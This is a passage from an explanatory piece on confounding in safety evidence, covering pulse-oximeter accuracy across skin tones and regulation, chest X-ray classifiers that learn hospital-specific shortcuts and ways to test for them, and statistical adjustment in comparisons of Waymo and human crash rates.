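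Laboratory studies that compare people by pigmentation help with that. The FDA cites such studies, including one from 2005, as evidence that some oximeters differ in accuracy between light and dark skin, especially at low saturations. In 2022 it partnered with the University of California San Francisco on a study of adults in hospital, and with Stanford University on one of children. Both studies are prospective, meaning that researchers plan the measurements before collecting data, and compare patients with different levels of skin pigmentation. They also examine poor circulation, the next candidate.

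An oximeter needs a pulse in the finger, and its readings become less reliable when little blood gets there. Worse circulation among the Black patients in the records could therefore produce a gap. Sjoding's team adjusted the Michigan figures for age, sex and a score of how well the heart and circulation were working, and the rates hardly changed, at 11.4% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. The study of children adjusted for drugs that support circulation, and the odds of hidden low oxygen were still 2.16 times as high for Black children. Neither adjustment measures blood flow in the finger. An FDA advisory panel concluded in 2022 that factors such as poor circulation explain some of the difference, so this doubt is only partly resolved.

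Differences in severity of illness can also distort the comparison. An oximeter with identical errors for everyone would still hide more cases in a group where low oxygen was more common, because there would be more cases to hide. Sjoding's team also calculated a figure that is less affected by this, the probability that a reading taken when blood oxygen saturation was below 88% would be lower than one taken when it was not. It was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. This probability does not depend on how common low oxygen is, though it may depend on how severe the cases are. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, also found more hidden low oxygen among Black patients on general wards, so the gap is not confined to intensive care. It cites a study of 19 Black adults that found no significant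 difference by race, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

By the E-value calculation from the smoking debate, a single confounder could explain the Michigan ratio of 3.3 only if it were about six times as common among Black patients and made hidden low oxygen about six times as likely. For the other hospitals, the figure is about five. Adjustment seems unlikely to have missed differences in circulation or illness that large, although several smaller problems could add up.

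The evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of pooled studies, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common among Black patients but finds too little evidence for firm conclusions about the effect on their health. Patients with hidden low oxygen tend to do worse, but few studies test how much of that harm results from the misleading reading.

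### The FDA's 2025 draft

In January 2025 the FDA proposed replacing the 2013 guidance. The draft recommends a laboratory test on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least 3,000 pairs of readings. One of its two measures of skin tone is the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades that an observer compares with the participant's forehead. At least a quarter of participants should fall in each of three bands of shades (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10).

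The other is the individual typology angle, which testers calculate from an instrument's measurements of lightness (L*) and of the balance between yellow and blue (b*):

ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*], in degrees

Darker skin has a lower angle. The angle is about −59° when L* is 30 and b* is 12, for example. The draft recommends that at least half the people in the darkest band have an angle of −50° or less, which stops a company from filling the band with people at its lightest end. It also recommends measuring the angle where the sensor sits, since skin color can differ between a finger and a forehead.

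The pooled Arms must still be below 3%. The mean error must also differ by no more than 3.5 points between any two bands for saturations from 70% to 85%, and by no more than 1.5 points for higher saturations. The same limits apply to a 100-degree change in the angle at the sensor.

Under the draft, companies should show all this with statistical significance. Having too few dark-skinned participants therefore makes a pass hard to prove, whereas under a pooled test it made a failure hard to see. On the assumptions of the earlier example, with 50 people in each band, the margin on a difference between two bands is about 0.6 points. The measured difference would therefore have to be less than about 0.9 points for an oximeter to meet the 1.5-point limit.

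The draft is open to several criticisms. At low saturations, where errors are most dangerous, an oximeter could read 2.5 points higher for dark skin and still pass. The 2022 advisory panel had also proposed a lower limit on Arms than the draft does. The new sample would represent skin tones well, but healthy volunteers reveal little about patients with poor circulation. The recommendations apply when a company submits a device for clearance, so they would not require new tests of oximeters that hospitals already own, and they are not legally binding even for new devices.

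As of October 2026, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "Under Construction", below both priority lists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit.

The international standard has changed faster. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the maximum allowed Arms and makes manufacturers determine how the mean error varies with pigmentation.

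### What can be fixed, and where

The first step is to collect better test data, because without them nobody knows which oximeters have the problem. A company can measure participants' skin tone, recruit enough people in each skin-tone band, and publish the error for each band alongside the pooled figure. These steps don't change the readings an oximeter gives at the bedside.

Changing the reading requires work on the device. A manufacturer can recalibrate it on a more varied group, use a narrower band of light or process the signal differently. In June 2026, Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared an oximeter with a new processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. The company tested it on people across the full range of skin tones, but the announcement includes no error figures by skin tone. Subtracting a fixed amount for Black patients would be a bad repair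 because it would overcorrect for those with lighter skin and would not reduce the wider scatter that Burnett and colleagues found.

For oximeters already in use, the remaining option is better instructions. The FDA's draft includes sample warnings to watch for symptoms such as breathlessness or bluish lips and not to rely on the oximeter alone. The draft also recommends that newly tested devices carry a statement that they perform comparably across skin tones (Healio, 2025). According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, Medtronic has agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures about possible errors in people with darker skin.

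A nurse cannot tell from a warning whether the 93% on the screen is wrong, or by how much. A blood test can show this, but only for the moment when the blood is drawn. In the study of veterans, a recent blood test that agreed with the oximeter gave some assurance that a later normal reading was safe, but less for Black patients than for White patients.

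## Chest X-ray classifiers: a model that reads the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that gives each image a score for how likely it is to show a disease such as pneumonia. Its developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images instead of writing rules for what pneumonia looks like. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels. Anything in an image that helps to predict the label can affect the score, including traces of the scanner's make. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not the medical sign the developers wanted the network to learn.

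A chest X-ray classifier can score higher on pooled images from two hospitals than on images from either hospital alone. Pooling causes a different problem with pulse oximeters, where the pooled error can hide a failure in one group of patients.

### How pooling raises the score

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

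In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays. 360 of the X-rays from A show pneumonia, and 40 of those from B do. The hospitals also use different scanners and put different markers in the corner of the image.

```
                 hospital
                /        \
               v          v
        pneumonia       scanner, corner marker
            |                  |
            v                  v
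     shadows in lungs          |
             \                /
              v              v
             classifier's score
```

The hospital is a confounder because it influences both how likely a patient in the data is to have pneumonia and what the image looks like outside the lungs. The marker therefore predicts pneumonia, although neither causes the other.

Hospital A supplies 90% of the images with pneumonia (360 of 400) but 40% of those without (640 of 1,600). A randomly drawn pair with one image of each kind falls into one of three groups. The last two columns give the chance that each classifier ranks the pair correctly.

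| Pair of images | Share of pairs | Classifier that uses only the hospital | Classifier that uses the hospital and the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from A, healthy from B | 54% | 1 | 1 |
| Both from the same hospital | 42% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Pneumonia from B, healthy from A | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| AUC on all images | | 0.75 | 0.855 |

The first classifier has an AUC of 0.75 without using any information about the patients' lungs. At either hospital alone, its AUC would be 0.5. The second has an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital but appears to reach 0.855 when the hospitals' data are pooled.

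The extra accuracy is calculated correctly, since a patient at A really is more likely to have pneumonia. But a doctor at A already knows which hospital her patients are in. She wants to know which of them have pneumonia, and the relevant figure for that is 0.75.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the neural networks' AUC on images not used to train them.

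| Trained on | Tested on the same source | Tested on the other large source | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looks much better than the others, but its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the pooled test. By the arithmetic of the invented example, a classifier with those two within-hospital scores that also ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would reach about 0.93. The difference between the hospitals is therefore large enough to explain the whole jump in AUC when the images are pooled.

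Pooling did harm by making the internal test a poor guide to performance at a new hospital. It did not clearly make the network perform worse elsewhere. The pooled network's Indiana score is the highest in that column, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have been enough, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of an image's 49 regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

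Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that can identify the hospital also use it to diagnose pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every set had a pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The Indiana figures are too imprecise to prove a decline there, but the internal rise is well beyond chance and is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

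### COVID-19 from two sets of sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected patients from another. This is the most extreme form of the two-hospital example. If all the sick patients come from A and all the healthy ones from B, a classifier that only recognises the source has an AUC of 1.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as these developers. The positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from journal figures and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. The networks did well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

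Networks trained on the Spanish images instead still did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset, even though the positive and negative images now came from one region. The positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, over different periods, so the networks could still infer the label from the source.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the gap. It was the same in simpler networks and in networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, though this is a rough estimate because some of the loss could come from ordinary differences in image quality. The images did contain genuine signs that a network could learn. When the team trained another network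 to make negative images look positive, it changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

### Whether larger models still do it

The networks in both studies are small by current standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. More varied training data might weaken the cues from any one hospital.

So far it has not removed them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined foundation models for microscope images of tissue and found that the medical centre substantially influenced every one. For chest X-rays, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network that could tell four large public datasets apart almost perfectly. All the images were taken from the same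 direction, so the network could not have used the view to identify the source. Seven widely used disease classifier designs also did substantially worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on.

Medical vision-language models learn from images together with written reports. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered information about an image's source from the numbers these models use to represent the image. Their source labels came from how the dataset's files were organised, not from verified hospital records, so the result does not show that the models can identify a hospital.

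Evidence that these models use shortcuts in diagnosis is thinner. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied how MedCLIP, a vision-language model, handles pneumothorax. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts a diagnosis the patient already has. An older network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For a classifier built on MedCLIP, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812.

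This apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the two classifiers differed in more than size and the drain labels were unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues found drains in three of the five images they checked that were labelled "no drain". They also measured the model's confidence at successive layers and saw signs of shortcuts, but they advise caution because of the errors in the data.

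*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that being able to recover the hospital from a model does not show that the model relies on it, the same distinction Zech's experiment was designed to test. Larger models clearly still carry information about the source, but how much their diagnoses depend on it is less certain.

### Testing at a hospital outside the training data

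Unlike Fisher's genotype, the hospital is usually recorded, so the easiest check is to calculate the AUC within each hospital. A model then gains nothing from ranking one hospital above another, but it can still benefit from cues that vary within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which Zech and colleagues realised only after looking at the images.

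External validation means testing the model on X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training data. A clear fall in AUC refutes the claim that the internal score will hold elsewhere. The fall does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have milder cases or label them differently.

A stable AUC is also inconclusive, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is associated with the disease at both the training and external hospitals, it can raise the external AUC. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need it.

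The AUC can also make external performance look better than it would be in practice. Zech's pooled network had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana. When set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia there, compared with 29% in the pooled internal test.

### Hiding the lungs

A negative control is a test in which the effect should disappear, so any remaining effect points to a fault. For an X-ray classifier, the experimenter covers the lungs in the images. If only the lungs carry information about the disease, the AUC should fall to 0.5.

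In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained and tested networks on images from PadChest, a large Spanish dataset, after placing a box over the lungs. The networks still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. Birth year, sex and beam direction, without any image, gave only 0.60, so they alone do not explain the result. PadChest comes from a single hospital, so the cues must vary within that hospital.

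They ran a similar test on eye photographs, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.68 for full images and either 0.58 or 0.44 without the disc, depending on the shape of the mask, so the control can give a result close to chance.

A score of 0.74 without lungs refutes the assumption that the rest of the image is uninformative. A network trained on covered images has to use whatever is left, but one trained on full images might not rely on the surroundings, so Sourget and colleagues tested that kind too. These networks did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible, which suggests that they depended heavily on the surroundings. The result is not conclusive, because lungs on a black background are unlike anything in the training images, and some diseases have real signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart.

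A result of 0.5 would rule out useful cues outside the mask. It would not rule out hospital-specific contrast or noise inside the lungs.

### Changing one cue

A more direct test is to alter only the suspected cue. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The swap raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by 13.85, which multiplied the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. For the positive patient, the new marker lowered the log odds by 5.63, more than any random patch did.

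This refutes the claim that the network ignores markers. If the swap had made no difference, it would have ruled out reliance on the marker only, so someone has to think of each cue before it can be tested. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies the idea to the data instead of the finished model. It uses networks each designed to detect one cue, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether they can separate positive images from negative ones. They could in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

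Attribution maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affected a score, can suggest which cues to test. DeGrave's maps often highlighted markers, image corners and the diaphragm, and these highlights led to the swaps.

A map shows only location, so one that highlights the lungs doesn't establish whether the network detected pneumonia there or one hospital's way of processing images. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their maps often fell within the chest but were ambiguous for false alarms and for patients with medical devices, and they do not treat the maps as proof of what caused a score. A map that highlights the lungs does little to rule out confounding, but one that highlights a marker is a good reason to do a swap test.

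### Repairs and their costs

The best repair is to collect both positive and negative cases from every institution in a study, as DeGrave and Janizek recommended in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. This takes time, which was scarce in 2020. Discarding images until the disease rates match is quicker but wasteful. In the invented example, bringing hospital A down to B's rate of 4% would mean keeping only 27 of its 360 pneumonia images.

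Reweighting keeps all the images but makes some count more than others:

weight = P(disease status) × P(hospital) / P(disease status and hospital together)

A pneumonia image from B gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.02 = 5, and one from A gets 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56. These weights make pneumonia equally common at both hospitals. But B's 40 pneumonia images now carry half the weight of all 400, so the network may learn the peculiarities of those 40 patients. For estimating an average, the 400 weighted images give only about as much precision as 144 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help when one source has no positive cases to weight, as in the COVID-19 data.

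Developers can also remove the cue. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared full images with images masked to show mainly the lungs. Full images gave the best average AUC across diseases, 0.794, while loose masking helped to identify normal X-rays. It is hard to know how much of the lost accuracy was valid, because masking might remove a shortcut, a real sign of disease outside the lungs, or both, and an internal test can't distinguish the two.

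Another approach trains the network to perform consistently across sources. In adversarial training, a second network predicts the hospital from the first network's internal representation, and training penalises the first network when that prediction is correct. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes applying this to UNI, a tissue-image model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

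That is a small loss, but it may not be typical. In chest X-ray experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, a related adversarial method became unstable as they increased the penalty, and the technique that removed the most source information also reduced the model's usefulness the most. According to the review, hospitals can differ in how severe their patients' disease is, so a network forced to ignore the hospital may also lose real medical information. When the source and the disease match perfectly, no training method of this kind can tell them apart.

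Finally, the developers can narrow the intended use, for example to the hospital that supplied the data. Fewer patients then benefit, and the narrower claim still needs testing. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on its first dataset and 0.67 on a second from the same institution. The second dataset ran about eleven months later than the first.

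### Claims about data in an assurance case

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives developers a pattern for arguing that a learned model is safe enough for its purpose. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses AMLAS for models with one specific task, and describes justifying the training and test data as a key part of the argument. AMLAS groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

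Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia classifier on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images and wants to use it in the emergency department of a third hospital. Each requirement becomes a claim, and each claim can have a defeater. The defeater for the completeness claim is invented, and the others come from Zech's data.

| Requirement | Claim about the data | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images resemble those the emergency department will produce | About 93% of the Mount Sinai portable scans with a recorded department came from inpatient wards |
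| Completeness | The images cover the patients and equipment the classifier will meet | None came from the make of scanner that the third hospital uses |
| Balance | No source has a much higher rate of pneumonia than another | The rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct | The Mount Sinai labels count pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility |

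The balance claim has to cover combinations of disease and source, because a dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients could still have all its sick patients from one hospital. Each combination also needs enough patients, as each skin-tone group did in the oximeter trials. The defeater in the table undercuts the inference from the pooled AUC of 0.931 to good performance at a third hospital, even if every label is right.

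The accuracy defeater undermines the test result. If the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, a network that has learnt the fault gets a better score. Rafferty and Rajan describe a crude fault of this kind in a public dataset, where the labelling software recorded pneumonia from a report that read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also treats datasets as needing their own safety requirements. It would apply to the pedestrian detector but not to X-ray software. The same balance defeater could arise for the detector if most of the training pictures with pedestrians came from one city and most of the empty streets from another.

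Balancing the data across hospitals would not resolve the doubt about chest drains, because drains are associated with pneumothorax at every hospital. A developer who wants to claim that a classifier finds untreated pneumothorax needs test images from patients who have not yet had a drain.

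## Driverless cars: comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and claims that they have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Place is a confounder here, much as the hospital was in the X-ray studies, because Waymo drives more in some places than others and some places are more dangerous for any car. Researchers know where both groups drove, so they can correct for place.

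### What Waymo has reported

Since 2021, companies that run automated cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo takes its crash counts from those reports and compares them with human benchmarks that it builds from police records and official estimates of miles driven. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the rate of crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo.

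| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

More serious outcomes are rarer, so their estimates are less precise.

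| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. This makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

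The newest of Waymo's peer-reviewed comparisons, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type where 404 were expected. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, estimated an 80% reduction in injury crashes. That estimate has hardly changed as the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, although Waymo has changed its method in that time.

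### Weighting both groups by the same mix

To correct for a recorded confounder, statisticians divide the data into strata, which are groups within which the confounder is roughly constant. They then average each side's rates using one common set of weights:

adjusted rate = sum over strata of (share of the common mix in the stratum × rate in the stratum)

If the strata are day and night and each gets equal weight, the new pedestrian detector has a miss rate of 7% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12%) and the old one has a miss rate of 5.5%, as mentioned earlier.

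The old detector has a lower miss rate than the new one both by day and by night, so its overall rate is also lower whenever both are given the same mix of day and night trials. The mix changes only the size of the rates. With 90% of trials by day, they would be 3.0% for the new detector and 1.9% for the old. If the new detector were better by day and worse by night, the result of the comparison would depend on the mix, and the carmaker would have to choose a mix that matched how people would use the car.

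Waymo uses its own mileage as the common mix. Its overall human benchmark for injury crashes is the average of the city benchmarks, weighted by the miles that Waymo drove in each city:

(92.1 × 1.95 + 82.4 × 6.71 + 67.1 × 2.49 + 21.1 × 3.25 + 8.6 × 6.44) / 271.3 ≈ 3.77

It does the same within each city, dividing the map into small cells, working out the human crash rate in each, and giving more weight to the cells where its cars drive most. The choice of weights between cities matters little. If all five cities counted equally, the reduction would be 84% instead of 82%.

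The formula gives a fair comparison only if the strata cover every important confounder. Two cars in the same stratum must face similar risks apart from who is driving. Each stratum also needs data from both groups, but for some conditions one group has none. Waymo's current cities get no appreciable snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

### Hours, streets and weather

Weighting by place does not correct for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues filled this gap with traffic data from the company Inrix. They found that human crash rates on surface streets peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at roughly two to six times the overall average.

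Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving late at night and in densely populated areas than human drivers did. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. The confounding therefore made Waymo look worse than it was, whereas the crew schedule made the new pedestrian detector look better. After adjustment, over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer serious or fatal ones (78% to 100%).

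This may also explain an odd result that Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though not all of Waymo's sensors depend on visible light. A fleet that drives more at night will tend to have a larger share of its crashes at night, even if it handles darkness well.

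Differences in speed limits are harder to dismiss. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may do far more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, or it may avoid most of the crashes that happen on faster streets. We would need mileage by speed limit to distinguish these explanations. The comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's map cells should account for some of the remaining difference, but a single cell can contain both a quiet street and a fast main road.

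To explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, a single unmeasured confounder would need to be about 11 times as common in one group as in the other and to multiply the risk by about 11, according to the E-value calculation from the smoking debate. A difference in the streets where the two groups drive could more easily explain part of the reduction.

Comparing crash rates within the same counties also controls only partly for weather. Driverless cars and human drivers face the same climate there, but they may not drive equally often when it rains.

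### Variables that should be left alone

Adjusting for everything on record, including how fast each car was travelling, could hide some of the benefit of Waymo's driving. Speed is partly the driver's choice, so it is part of the effect under study, like slow image processing in the detector example.

Adjusting for a consequence of the cause can also create a false difference. Suppose a driverless car and a human driver each make 1,000 trips. Each meets a real hazard on 100 trips and crashes on 5 of those, so they are equally safe. The driverless car brakes hard only on its 100 trips with a hazard. The human brakes hard on the trips with a hazard and on 100 others, after looking away and misjudging a gap. An analyst who compares only the trips with hard braking finds a crash rate of 5% for the car and 2.5% for the human. The driverless car appears twice as dangerous because half of the human's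 hard-braking trips involved no real hazard.

Studying only crashes raises a similar problem, since a crash is a consequence of how the car drives. In Waymo's data, the rate of injury crashes involving front-to-rear collisions between vehicles was 48% lower than the human rate. These collisions still made up 88 of the 183 injury crashes, or 48%, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers, because other types of crash had fallen further. The shares alone could therefore make Waymos seem prone to such collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in this way. Its method needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

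### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. If 68% of injury crashes are reported, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 corrects it, raising it by 47%.

That correction is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Without it, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

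The serious-injury count may be too low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. With only three confirmed crashes, seven more would reduce the estimate from 95% to 83%.

Minor crashes are harder to compare. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including incidents too trivial for most drivers to report to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, therefore discarded Waymo's trivial crashes instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers left unreported.

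In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or did not involve the automation, and two that were inadequately described. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

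They judged 22% of the incidents reportable or possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such incidents involving Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64 gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

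That interval does not cover errors of judgement. For example, Teoh and colleagues treated a crash as unlikely to reach the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. If human drivers do report many such crashes, the comparison favours Waymo. But Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which is more than half of the roughly 340 to 380 driverless incidents that the published percentages imply it had in total. The researchers counted fewer than one in five of those incidents as reportable.

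IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. The benchmark may also explain it. IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, without Waymo's weighting by map cell, so it may have compared driving in the dense city with safer driving outside it. For injury crashes, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

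Comparisons of crash rates can mislead when the rates use different units. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A Waymo fleet's rate counts Waymos that crash, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with that baseline would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

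### The car, the blame and the software

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety features. Whether this is a confounder depends on the claim. A city that wants to know what happens when Waymos replace ordinary traffic should count the newer vehicles as part of the change. To claim that its software drives better than people, Waymo has to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the newer vehicles.

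*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the gap. However, people who buy new cars may also drive differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vehicle age.

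Waymo's lower injury rate does not seem to be explained by trips without passengers, which leave fewer people in the car to be injured. Airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as injuries. If empty cars were the explanation, airbag deployments should have fallen less, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

The main comparisons count crashes regardless of blame, including those that other drivers caused, which makes the test stricter. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often. If Waymos braked unpredictably, one might expect other vehicles to rear-end them more often. The comparisons still have a small gap. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so the count would miss a collision between two other cars that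 swerved around a stopped Waymo.

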